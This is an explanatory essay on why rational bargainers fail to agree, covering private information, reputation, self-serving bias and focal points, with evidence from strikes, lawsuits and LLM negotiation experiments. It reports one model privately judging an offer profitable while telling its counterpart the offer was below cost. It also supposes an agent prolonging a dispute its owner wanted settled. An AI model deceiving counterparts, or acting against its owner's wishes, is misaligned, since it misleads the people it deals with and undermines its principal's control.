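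In Liang and Xu's experiment, by contrast, patience changed the split but had little effect on whether the agents reached a deal. Copies of the same model agreed in 98% to 99.4% of negotiations under every combination of discount factors.

凤凰网 reports that the more cooperative agents in Project Swap deliberately accepted books their owners had ranked lower, so that everyone could take one home. Anthropic wanted every participant to get a book, so this made sense for the market as a whole. But an owner who only wanted the best possible book might feel the agent had failed to represent them.

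## Why does private information make rational bargainers fail?

In Rubinstein's game, A can make an offer that B will only just accept, because A knows what waiting is worth to B. Negotiators rarely know this much. Suppose A has booked a block of time on the cluster and B wants to buy it. The block is worth between $0 and $120 to each of them, with every amount equally likely, and neither knows the other's figure.

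### Why both sides shade the truth

Suppose A writes down an asking price and B writes down a bid, and neither sees the other's number. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Suppose also that the block is worth $60 to A, and A expects B to bid honestly. If A also asks for its true value, they trade half the time and A's expected gain is $7.50. If A asks for $80, they trade only a third of the time, but A's expected gain rises to $10.

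If A asks slightly more than its honest price, it loses only the deals that would have gained it almost nothing, and it gets a better price in all the others. B has the same reason to bid slightly below its true value, so honesty can't be an equilibrium of this game.

LLM agents also misstate their values. In one exchange from *Who Should Know What?*, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling GPT-5.1 a good that cost Sonnet 22.4 and was worth 26.6 to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 offered 25. Sonnet noted in its private reasoning that this price would be profitable, but replied that it was below cost. Sonnet then refused GPT-5.1's final offer of 26, and both got nothing.

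### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A cleverer procedure can't solve this problem completely. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a buyer and a seller who are both neutral towards risk. Their values are independent, each can lie anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap. Under these conditions, no procedure has all four of the following properties:

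- Each side does best by reporting its value honestly, if it expects the other to be honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever its value.
- No outsider contributes money.
- The good changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.

The theorem applies to any form of haggling, including haggling in which people lie, even though the first property requires honesty. An arbitrator could ask both sides for their true values and then tell, on their behalf, whatever lies they would have told. Every equilibrium of every bargaining procedure therefore has an honest equivalent with the same outcomes. This is called the revelation principle.

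Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, give a short proof. For the block of cluster time, it has four steps:

1. One way to get honest reports is to give each side the whole gain from trade. If the block is worth $60 to A and $96 to B, B pays $60 and A receives $96, so each gains $36. An agent's report affects whether they trade but not the price it faces, so neither can gain by lying.
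2. A receives $36 more than B pays, so an outsider must supply $36, which is as much as the trade is worth. The possible gain averages $20 per meeting, counting meetings where no trade is worthwhile, so the subsidy also averages $20.
3. Any other honest and efficient procedure gives the agents the same expected gains, apart from a fixed fee or bonus. If B's value rises by $1, its expected gain must rise by $1 times its chance of getting the block, or B would do better to report some other value. Efficiency determines that chance.
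4. The outsider could try to recover the subsidy by charging both agents to take part. But A gains nothing if its value is $120, and B gains nothing if its value is $0, so in those cases they would refuse to pay any fee. The outsider still has to supply $20.

With other overlapping ranges, fees can recover some of the subsidy but never all of it.

The theorem holds even when transaction costs are zero, so lowering them, as the "Coasean Singularity" would, can't eliminate bargaining failure while values remain private.

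### When the theorem does not apply

This failure requires the two ranges to overlap. If A's value were never above $50 and B's never below $60, they could always trade at $55. Ausubel and colleagues point out that uncertainty about patience alone needn't cause failure either, because parties who know each other's values can trade at any price between those values.

Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two privately informed parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough.

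Shared ownership also helps. In a 1987 result that Ausubel and colleagues describe, two owners with uniformly distributed values can arrange an efficient buyout if neither owns more than 78.9% of the asset. If A and B each owned half the block, neither would know whether it would be buying or selling, so neither would have a clear reason to overstate or understate its value. Whoever allocates the cluster's hours can therefore affect how well later trading works.

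The problem is worse if only one side knows the quality of the good. Suppose B always values the block at 1.5 times its value to A, but only A knows that value, which is again between $0 and $120. At a price of $80, A sells only if it values the block at less than $80, which is $40 on average. B would then pay $80 for a block worth $60 to it on average. B would lose on average at any other price too, so they never trade, although trade could always benefit both. Ausubel and colleagues show that no other procedure would do better.

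### How much do the parties lose?

Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium of the sealed-offer game in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). In the cluster example, if the block is worth s to A and b to B,

A asks for (2/3)s + 30 and B bids (2/3)b + 10.

If the block is worth $60 to A, A asks for $70. If it is worth $96 to B, B bids $74 and they trade at $72. If it is worth only $84 to B, B bids $66 and they don't trade, although B values the block $24 more than A does. In this equilibrium, they trade only when B values the block at least $30 more than A does, which is a quarter of the full range of possible values.

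The agents gain $16.88 on average (9/64 of $120), which is 84% of the possible $20 (1/6 of $120). Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure without a subsidy can do better in this case. The agents miss 44% of the beneficial deals but lose only 16% of the value, because the missed deals are the least valuable.

Simpler rules can come fairly close. If a platform let A and B trade only at a fixed price of $60, neither could gain by lying, and they would realise 75% of the possible gains. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can realise at least half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. By Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula, a platform that maximised its own profit would allow a trade only when the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost by at least $60, which would realise half of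 the possible gains.

Competition reduces the loss quickly. In a model that Ausubel and colleagues describe, with equal numbers of buyers and sellers and one market price, doubling the number of traders cuts the inefficiency to roughly a quarter. The theorem therefore matters most in negotiations with few alternatives, such as those between two large AI developers.

The 84% result also requires the agents to walk away from deals they know to be good. In 22% of meetings, the offers show that B values the block more than A does, but by less than $30, so they don't trade. The agents would then want to try again, but if they expected a second chance, they would make less generous first offers. Ausubel and colleagues show that the theorem and the efficiency limit also apply to bargaining that takes place over time, if both sides discount the future at the same rate.

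### Delay as a screen and a signal

Now suppose only A makes offers, and both agents know the block is worth nothing to A. B values it at either $90 or $30, with equal probability, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10%. If A could commit to a price of $90 forever, its expected gain would be $45. But after a refusal, A would know that B's value was $30 and would want to cut the price. B can foresee this, so it would refuse to pay $90 even if the block were worth $90 to it.

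In equilibrium, A first asks for $36 and, if B refuses, then asks for $30. If B's value is $90, accepting at once gives it $54, and waiting gives it 90% of $60, which is also $54, so B is willing to accept the first offer. If B has the lower value, it waits for the second. A's expected gain is $31.50, slightly more than the $30 it would get by asking for $30 immediately.

A is screening, which means making offers that different types of buyer answer differently. B's refusal signals a low value. A can believe this signal because a high-value buyer loses more by waiting than a low-value one does.

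If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by only 1%, A's first price falls to $30.60. This is an example of the Coase conjecture. Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good would lose its market power if it could change its price often. As rounds become shorter, the first price approaches the lowest value the buyer might have, and the delay disappears. Fast software would therefore be bad at separating high-value buyers from low-value ones unless its owner could stop it from lowering its price.

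This form of the conjecture requires certainty that the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by some minimum amount. If there might be no deal that benefits both parties, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies and faster offers can't remove all the inefficiency. Cramton studied this case in 1984, in an earlier paper also called *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, and argued that the parties must reveal some of their private information before they can agree.

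According to Ausubel and colleagues, letting the informed party, B, make some of the offers can cause more delay than having A make them all. When they take turns, B can use its turns to make offers too low for A to accept, whatever B's value is. But if B makes every offer, it offers A's known cost and they trade at once.

Some LLM agents seem to use gradual concessions in this way. As a seller, the most successful model in the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues opened far above its cost and then conceded in measured steps. It got the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of agreement. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination, since buyers who resist longer pay less. Buyers who conceded quickly got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

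### LLM agents against a solved equilibrium

Liang and Xu tested screening and signalling more directly in their supply-chain experiment, where only the buyer knew whether average demand was 80 or 40 units. In the equilibrium they calculated for comparison, when the buyer opens, its first offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts. When the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts.

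| Copies of the same model | LLM agents | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that reached agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Rounds to agreement | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible surplus, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of the possible surplus after discounting | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The agents therefore found most of the available value but took more than twice as long as necessary. The last row probably overstates what their owners would lose in practice, because discount factors of 0.4 to 0.9 are steep for rounds that last seconds.

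The buyers behaved roughly as the theory predicts. When they made the first offer, high-demand buyers proposed 78 units on average and low-demand buyers proposed 42. Low-demand buyers tried to reveal their type much more often than high-demand buyers did, while high-demand buyers were more likely to pretend that demand was low. However, high-demand buyers pretended least when they were impatient, which is when they have the strongest reason to pretend in equilibrium.

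The sellers were worse at screening. Their opening offers averaged about 60 units, halfway between the two demand levels, instead of separating the two types of buyer. The strongest models took longer than the weakest, at 3.25 rounds against 2.75, but realised 98.9% of the surplus, compared with 91% for the weakest. The weakest models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. Two older models without reasoning abilities, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for most of those losses.

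### Pretending to be inflexible

Two agents can know each other's values and still be unsure whether the other will compromise. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) showed that a small chance of meeting an inflexible opponent can cause a long delay. It is reasonable to suspect that a software agent is inflexible, because its owner can program it to insist on a fixed share.

Suppose A and B are dividing the 24 hours again, and each hour of delay reduces the value of a deal to each of them by 10%. Each has a 1% chance of being a program that will never accept less than 16 hours. A flexible agent can pretend to be such a program by demanding 16 hours. Whichever agent gives in first gets eight hours, and the other gets 16.

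Waiting for an hour costs an agent 10% of the eight hours it could have had, or 0.8 hours. If the other agent gives in, it gains eight hours. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the other gives in is at least 10% an hour. In equilibrium, each flexible agent is exactly indifferent, so concessions come from each side at that rate. If A and B demand shares a and b, and B's discount rate is r, the general formula for A's rate of concession is

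r(1 − a)/(a + b − 1).

Since each agent is indifferent between waiting and giving in immediately, its expected payoff is equivalent to receiving only eight hours now. Delay destroys a third of the surplus on average. If neither gives in for 46 hours, each can be sure the other is inflexible, and they will never agree.

In this example, making inflexibility less likely doesn't help, because the two agents are exactly matched. A more moderate demand breaks the tie. Suppose the inflexible version of A would insist on only 12 hours. The formula then gives concession rates of 30% an hour for A and 20% for B. At those rates, A would prove itself inflexible sooner than B would, so in equilibrium a flexible B often gives in at the start. Overall, B does so 78% of the time. A's expected payoff rises to about 11 hours and B's to 12. If the chance of inflexibility were 0.1% instead of 1%, B would give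 in at once 90% of the time.

Abreu and Gul proved that when the agents can choose among many possible demands, delay disappears as inflexibility becomes very unlikely. The agents then divide the surplus in inverse proportion to their discount rates, as in Rubinstein's game. The details of who makes offers hardly matter, as long as both agents can make offers often.

*Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) tested the model in a laboratory. It introduced opponents with fixed demands and found that people imitated these opponents, as the model predicts.

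### Does disclosure solve the problem?

If private values cause failure, revealing them might help. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in *Who Should Know What?* (November 2026) with ten models and three levels of information. At the lowest level, each agent knew only its own values or costs. At the middle level, it also had partial information about the others, and at the highest, it knew their exact values. The experimenters supplied this information truthfully, so the agents didn't have to prove anything to each other.

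The models played three games: bargaining over the price of one good, swapping goods of several kinds, and an auction in which three buyers and three sellers submitted prices simultaneously. The partial information was whether a profitable price existed in the bargaining game, and a ranking of values or costs in the other two. The table compares results under partial and exact information when copies of the same model played each other.

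| Game and measure | Model | Partial information | Exact information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, Nash score | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Bargaining, Nash score | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Auction, share of possible gains | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, share of possible gains | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Swapping two kinds of goods, share of possible gains | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
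| Swapping two kinds of goods, share of possible gains | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

The Nash score is the product of the two gains, scaled so that an equal split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. Because it combines efficiency with fairness, Grok 4.7's low score is misleading as a measure of bargaining failure. With exact information, its copies reached a deal every time, up from 80%, but the deals were very unequal. The seller got 98.7% of the surplus when it opened and only 17.4% when the buyer opened.

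This result is close to what game theory predicts. The bargaining games in the table allowed six messages, and the sixth could only accept or reject, so the agent that opened also made the last possible offer. If it knows the other agent's exact value, it can use that offer to demand almost everything. GPT-5.1 seems to have used this advantage. With exact information, 17 of its 30 negotiations reached a final offer, and in 13 of those it demanded more than it had demanded before.

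Exact information helped most when the possible gain was small. Erdogan and colleagues also paired four different models with each other, and exact information raised the Nash score for all six pairings when they bargained over small gains. Agents with private values are most likely to miss these deals, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium. When the possible gain was large, exact information lowered the score for all three pairings that included GPT-5.1.

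In the auctions, exact information lowered the total gains for nine of the ten models. To explain such losses, Erdogan and colleagues compare the gains that the agents' proposals made possible (finding value) with the gains the agents realised (capturing it). Claude Opus 5.5's prices ranked the buyers and sellers almost perfectly, and trades between the resulting pairs would have produced over 99% of the possible gains. But many sellers asked for more than their buyers had bid, so those pairs didn't trade.

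The auction resembles the game in which A and B write down their demands at the same time. Once agents know how much surplus there is, each can try to claim most of it, and in this auction they could not try again if their demands were incompatible. With exact information, the agents knew whether a deal existed, but they were still in conflict over who should gain from it.

When agents swapped goods, knowing exact values sometimes led them to replace a good proposal with one that was better for the agent making it but worse overall. With GPT-6 Sol, in markets where the second agent had more opportunity to do this, exact information raised that agent's gain by 11.1% of the maximum total but cut the first agent's gain by 22.5%. With ten kinds of goods, however, good trades were harder to find, and exact information raised the total gain for nine of the ten models. GPT-5.1's gains rose from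 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum.

A designer could also give the exact values to a mediator instead of the negotiators. Erdogan and colleagues tried this with four models in the two-good game. A third copy of each model acted as the mediator and proposed a trade meant to maximise the total gain, which each agent could accept or reject. The mediator came close to the maximum with exact values, while agents who bargained directly did better with only rankings. But the mediator had a different goal from the negotiators as well as different information, so the result doesn't show that it succeeded because the negotiators lacked the exact values.

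## Why do people fail to agree in strikes, lawsuits and experiments?

Suppose a union and a firm both foresee that a strike would last four weeks and end with a wage of $31 an hour. If they agreed to $31 today, the workers would keep four weeks' pay and the firm four weeks' output. If a theory can predict how a strike will end, the parties can use that prediction to avoid it. Economists call this puzzle the Hicks paradox, after John Hicks, who concluded in 1932 that most strikes result from faulty negotiation. Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007) quotes the economist John Kennan on two other explanations that Hicks suggested. The union may want a reputation for toughness, or at least one side may have private information.

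Lawsuits raise the same puzzle, because the parties could share the money they would otherwise spend on lawyers. James Kakalik and colleagues found in 1983 that plaintiffs in asbestos suits received only 37 cents of every dollar the two sides spent.

### The rival explanations

| Explanation | Why the parties don't settle at once | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | One side knows what it can afford, and only a costly delay makes its claim credible | More disputes where uncertainty is greater, and lower demands as a dispute goes on |
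| Excessive optimism | Each side expects to win more than the other thinks it will | Disputes mainly in close cases, where forecasts differ most |
| Self-serving fairness | Each side sincerely believes that the fair deal is the one that favours it | Failure even when both sides have the same information |
| Commitment and reputation | A side holds out so that its threats will be believed later | More disputes when the parties expect to bargain again |
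| Negotiators' own interests | A fight helps the negotiators but hurts the people they represent | Disputes that depend on politics within each side |

These causes are hard for outsiders to tell apart. *Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020) points out that a union and a firm may expect different outcomes because they have different information or because they interpret the same information differently.

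### Strikes

*Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (Cramton and Tracy, 1992) examined 5,002 US contract negotiations from 1970 to 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers. Of these, 10% led to a strike and 47% led to a holdout, in which workers stayed on under the expired contract's terms while talks continued. The median strike lasted 27 days and the mean was 43 days.

Many negotiators settled at the last moment. Excluding early renegotiations, only 12% of pairs settled before the old contract expired. On the expiration date, 15% of the remaining pairs settled, and 24% of those still talking settled the next day. The daily rate then dropped to about 4%, and within a week to about 2%. This rush is called the deadline effect, and Alvin Roth and colleagues also found it in laboratory bargaining. Negotiators lose little by waiting while the old contract is in force, and a late offer leaves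 the other side no time to ask for more. But a late offer also leaves no time to recover if either side has misjudged the other.

In Cramton and Tracy's model, only the firm knows how much the new contract is worth to it. The union makes a demand, and the firm accepts if its value v is above a cutoff m. Otherwise, the firm delays to signal that its value is lower, then offers a lower wage. In a holdout, the delay lasts for a fraction (m − v)/m of the contract period.

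For example, suppose the value is equally likely to be anything from 90 to 110 and the contract would last three years. The union's best cutoff is then about 100.5. About 53% of negotiations would lead to a dispute, and the average dispute would last about 57 days. In the real data, 57% led to a dispute, and those still unsettled the day after expiration lasted 65 days on average. Moderate uncertainty could therefore cause disputes about as common and as long as the real ones, though this match doesn't confirm the model, because the range of 90 to 110 is only an illustration. According to *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes* (Cramton and Tracy, 2002), the model always predicts disputes in more than half of negotiations, and less uncertainty makes them shorter.

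The model also predicts a shift from holdouts to strikes when inflation has eroded the old wage or temporary jobs are plentiful. Chun and colleagues report that most studies do find fewer strikes when unemployment is high, and that strikes are less common when real wages have risen before the contract expires.

Simpler screening models, in which the union keeps lowering its demand to find out what the firm can pay, fit the data less well. Strikes in these models become very short if the union can revise its demand quickly, as the Coase conjecture implies. Earlier signalling models avoided this problem, but they produced strikes as long as real ones only when interest rates were implausibly high.

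*Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data* (Kennan and Wilson, 1989) compared screening, signalling and war-of-attrition models using evidence from Canada and the United States. In a war of attrition, neither side knows how much waiting costs the other, and whoever gives in first loses the whole prize. Chun and colleagues think such models capture the character of strikes as contests of endurance. The models also explain why strikes often become less likely to end the longer they last. However, they usually have infinitely many equilibria. They also leave no room for compromise, so they suit disputes over recognising a union better than disputes over wages.

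Direct tests of whether private information explains strikes have given mixed results. Cramton and Tracy used unusual swings in a firm's share price as a measure of uncertainty about its profits. In the 1970s, US firms with larger swings had more strikes, but the relationship disappeared in the 1980s, and a study of Japan found the opposite. One theoretical objection to this explanation is that a firm that can't pay could open its books to the union, and once the least profitable firms did so, the next least profitable would have a reason to follow. But a firm's accounts don't fully reveal its prospects, so some uncertainty would probably remain.

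Ashenfelter and Johnson (1969) explained strikes by the union's internal politics. If members expect more than the firm will pay, leaders who accept a realistic offer can look like traitors. They may prefer a strike, which lasts until lost income lowers the members' expectations. Chun and colleagues also describe a model in which leaders want as many members as possible. In that model, leaders of a weak union may strike to show that it deserves to exist, while leaders of a strong one may accept too little to avoid risking its survival. In Canada, laws that required a vote before a strike reduced strikes, which fits the idea that leaders are sometimes keener to strike than members. Compulsory conciliation also reduced strikes, but cooling-off periods had no effect.

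### When patience makes conflict more likely

Even fully informed parties may fight if the winner will be stronger in later negotiations. In a model by Chun and colleagues, the union and the firm bargain repeatedly, and in each round they spend a total of e preparing for a possible strike. A strike costs each side C, and the union wins it with probability λ. If the union loses, it dissolves, so neither side ever has to prepare for a strike again. With a discount factor of δ, the parties can avoid strikes only if

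2C ≥ δ(1 − λ)e/(1 − δ).

The left side is the immediate cost of a strike to both parties, and the right side is the expected saving from never having to prepare again.

Suppose C = 5, e = 2 and λ = 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the right side is 9, which is below 10, so the parties can settle. With a discount factor of 0.95, it is 19, so they strike. More patient parties are therefore more likely to fight, because they care more about the future savings. They could avoid the strike if both promised to stop preparing for one, but neither can easily check whether the other has kept the promise.

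Concern for reputation can also lead to strikes. Hicks thought that a union must strike occasionally to keep its threats believable. In a model by Calabuig and Olcina, ordinary unions and firms imitate tough ones, as in the bargaining game of Abreu and Gul, and strikes last longer when the parties are more patient. The model predicts strikes mainly at the start of the relationship between a union and a firm. Chun and colleagues find this unsatisfying because real strikes tend to recur, perhaps because reputations fade.

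### Lawsuits

A lawsuit goes to trial if the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate by enough to outweigh the extra cost of a trial. Suppose that $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $10,000 more than a settlement. If the plaintiff thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, it won't accept less than $50,000. If the defendant thinks the plaintiff has a 30% chance, it won't pay more than $40,000, so they can't settle. With these costs, they go to trial whenever the plaintiff's estimate is more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's.

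George Priest and Benjamin Klein used this condition in 1984 to predict which cases go to trial. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains the 1984 model. Each side observes the facts with some error, and the errors matter most when the case is close to the legal threshold. If the plaintiff thinks the case is at the threshold and the defendant thinks it is one standard deviation below, they put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and 16%, and they go to trial. If both place the case two standard deviations lower, their estimates are 2.2% and 0.1%, and they settle. Trials are therefore mostly close cases. If both sides have the same amount at stake, the share of trials that plaintiffs win should approach half as forecasts become very accurate.

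If private information causes bargaining to fail, by contrast, doctors should win most malpractice trials. Suppose a doctor knows whether a treatment was negligent but the patient doesn't, so the patient demands the same settlement either way. A doctor who expects to lose will pay, and one who expects to win will refuse and go to trial. Studdert and Mello found that 23% of malpractice claims that didn't involve a medical error went to trial, compared with 10% of those that did. This fits the prediction, but doctors with reputations to protect may also have more at stake than patients, which could produce a similar pattern.

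*Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* (Waldfogel, 1998) found evidence for both accounts at different stages. Cases decided before trial had one-sided results, as private information predicts. But as the share of cases that went to trial fell, plaintiffs' success rate at trial moved towards 50%. Waldfogel attributes this to early rulings and settlements, which remove the likely winners and losers and leave the uncertain cases. Chang and William Hubbard also found support for Priest and Klein's model in about half a million observations from Taiwan.

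Most studies do not find that plaintiffs win exactly half of trials. Klerman and Lee argue that this doesn't necessarily refute the model, because the stakes are often unequal and forecasts are far from perfect. A deeper problem is that a plaintiff who learns that the defendant expects to win should ask what the defendant knows. If both sides took each other's estimates seriously, their forecasts should move closer together. Explaining why they don't requires either private information that the parties can't credibly share or a bias in how they interpret the evidence.

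### Self-serving judgments

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tested for such a bias by giving both sides the same information about the case. Pairs of business students read the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident, then played plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit. They had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without an agreement cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees. If they failed, the plaintiff got the amount a real judge had already awarded, which neither student knew. Their results affected their course grades.

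When students bargained in pairs as plaintiff and defendant under ordinary conditions, 35% of the pairs failed to settle. On average, the plaintiffs predicted an award almost $22,000 higher than the defendants did, although both had read the same file and had an incentive to predict accurately. When the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap fell below $5,000, only 4% of the pairs failed to settle, and average legal costs fell by half.

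An earlier version of the experiment, published in 1995, varied when people learned which side they were on. Of the pairs who knew their roles before reading the case, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards. This suggests that people interpret the evidence in their own favour as they read it, and don't merely exaggerate during the talks.

Warning people about the bias didn't help, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. The experiment on listing weaknesses had only 49 pairs, and the instructions may have hinted at what the researchers wanted. But there is other evidence for the bias. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found in a laboratory study that pairs with more biased ideas of fairness had longer strikes. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein,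 1997) also reports evidence of the bias among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

### When knowing more creates a dispute

People can also disagree about what should be equal, and each can defend a selfish demand with a principle they sincerely hold. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* describes a game in which two people divide 20 chips, worth $5 each to the first player and $20 each to the second. If they want equal money, the first player should get 16 chips and the second 4, so that each gets $80. If they want equal numbers of chips, each should get 10. If they want the largest total, the second player should take all 20, for $400.

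Roth and Malouf studied a similar conflict in 1979. Their players divided lottery tickets, each of which raised its holder's chance of winning a personal prize. Players who knew only their own prize usually split the tickets equally. When both players knew both prizes, their splits moved towards equal expected winnings. Nash's solution predicts no such change, because knowing the other player's prize doesn't alter either player's utilities.

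Roth and Murnighan later had two players divide 100 lottery tickets, with one playing for a $20 prize and the other for $5. An equal split gives each player a 50% chance of winning, while a 20–80 split in favor of the $5 player gives each an expected $4. When the $5 player knew both prizes, agreements clustered around these two divisions. That player then had a reason to reject the equal split, but the $20 player had no new reason to give it up.

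In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can only accept or refuse. If the other refuses, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but people typically refuse offers of less than a fifth about half the time. Refusing isn't a mistake for someone who would rather have nothing than an insulting share, but the outcome is still a bargaining failure because both players would have preferred a fairer division to nothing.

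### Evidence from markets

In the eBay study by Backus and colleagues, which found that patient buyers paid less, about a third of negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as expected when both sides know each other's values. Most of the others ended in a delayed agreement or no deal. Bergemann and colleagues note that sellers in this study gradually lowered their prices while buyers raised their offers, and that experienced traders got more of the surplus. Both sides also liked to split the difference between their latest offers, which is hard to explain with standard models.

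In some of the failed talks, no deal would have benefited both sides, so to count the lost trades, researchers must estimate what each side would have accepted. Larsen did this for wholesale used-car sales. The traders there are professionals and still lose beneficial trades, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation. Chun and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that private information has substantial costs.

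### Which causes would remain without human psychology?

In the accident experiment, a short exercise prevented nearly all the failures, so psychological bias can be a major cause of impasse. But both sides in that experiment had the same file, and real disputes usually involve private information as well. We can't tell from the field evidence what share of strikes or trials each cause explains.

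Of these causes, self-serving judgments and anger at low offers depend most on human psychology. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the strongest LLM agents closed nearly all feasible deals with a simulated counterpart, so they rarely refused good deals out of resentment. But LLMs learn from human writing, and their instructions usually state whose side they are on before they read about the case. People who knew their side before reading the case settled less often. A developer could check for this bias by giving copies of a model identical evidence and telling only some of them their role in advance.

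AI agents could also fail to settle because they are too optimistic. Two systems trained on different data could forecast a trial differently, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its confidence. Bargaining could also fail because an agent's interests differ from its owner's. For example, an agent whose developer rewarded it for winning concessions might prolong a dispute that its owner wanted to end.

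Private information, reputation and shifts in future power can all cause conflict between perfectly rational parties. Chun and colleagues describe models in which a national union strikes against one firm to show other firms that it is tough. Reputation may matter more for software. A company that uses the same agent in thousands of negotiations has a similar reason to refuse a good deal, because a concession in one could lead future opponents to demand more.

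## How do agents settle on one division when many are stable?

Two agents can know each other's values, have no reputation to protect, and still end up with nothing because they expected different divisions. The simplest model of this failure is the Nash demand game, in which the agents state their demands at the same time and get nothing if the demands are incompatible.

Every exact division of the 24 hours within B's cap is an equilibrium of this game, and so are demands of 24 and 24. A rational agent should ask for whatever the other leaves, but it can't do this without knowing what the other will ask for.

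### A little uncertainty

Nash narrowed the choice by supposing that the agents are slightly unsure how many hours are available. If A plans to ask for 16 hours and B for eight, asking for one more hour would raise A's gain by 1/16 and B's by 1/8. It would add the same risk for either agent that their requests together exceed the hours available, so B has more reason to ask for more. Their incentives are equal when each asks for 12 hours, which is Nash's solution.

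This argument, known as smoothing, depends on the kind of uncertainty. If an extra hour for A raised the risk only half as much as an extra hour for B, the balance would be at 16 hours for A and eight for B. Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, show that similar smoothing can support any weighted Nash solution. The agents might also be unsure about each other's demands rather than the number of hours. *Robustness to strategic uncertainty in the Nash demand game* (2018) shows that this leads to Nash's solution if both are equally unsure, and that otherwise the less uncertain agent gets the bigger share. The outcome also depends on what happens after incompatible demands. Anbarci and Boyd (2011), in *Nash demand game and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, studied a version in which the game may continue after such demands, and linked it to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution,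 which gives A 14.4 hours.

Smoothing also gives agents only a weak incentive to choose Nash's solution. If the uncertainty is small, an agent loses very little by sticking to another division that the opponent expects. *Focal Points and Bargaining* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people would find Nash's solution anyway. Sixteen groups of 12 people played a demand game with a slightly uncertain limit. In this game, 83 pairs of demands were so close to equilibrium that neither player could gain more than about a penny by changing their demand.

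Each group played ten practice rounds against a computer that steered them towards the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian or utilitarian solution. This worked in all four cases, but over the next 40 rounds the groups that had started at the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions moved away from them. By the end, the typical player's demands were optimal to within a fraction of a penny. The game's exact equilibria covered a small range that included both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, so the experiment can't show which of those two is more stable.

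Afterwards, the players tended to say that whatever division their own group had reached was fair. People's ideas of fairness may therefore come partly from the conventions they learn, as well as helping to create them.

### Focal points

Schelling thought people often settle on one division by using details that the payoffs leave out. A focal point is an outcome that stands out to both parties, so each expects the other to choose it. Schelling's example is two army commanders who stop their advance at the same river without talking. The river may give one side more land, but the other commander accepts it because no other line is as obvious to both.

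Experiments confirm that such cues work, but less well when they compete. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes a study in which two players held cards that were worth £10 if they pooled all four aces. When each held two aces, 95% asked for £5. When one player held three, splitting the money in proportion to aces would give £7.50 and £2.50, which competed with the equal split. Of the players with one ace, 48% asked for £5 and 33% for £2.50. Of those with three, 52% asked for £5, 24% for £6 and only 12% for £7.50. Some pairs therefore asked for more than £10 in total, and others for less.

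Even a tiny conflict of interest can make a focal point much less effective. In a study by Crawford and colleagues, players chose X or Y and won money only if they matched. When every match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, so two random players had a 64% chance of matching. When a match paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, and X and Y favoured different players, the chance fell to 38%.

The order of moves can also be a cue. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues, pairs chose between a split that gave player A 600 points and player B 200, and the reverse. They settled on A's preferred split in 19% of games when both moved at once, but in 62% when A moved first, even though B couldn't see A's move. A negotiation platform could create a similar cue by listing one agent before the other.

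LLMs have focal points too, but not always the same ones as people. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models. The models often matched each other as well as people did, but did worse on questions that depended on culture. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option in a randomly ordered list. If two agents both did this, they would fail to match whenever their lists began with different options.

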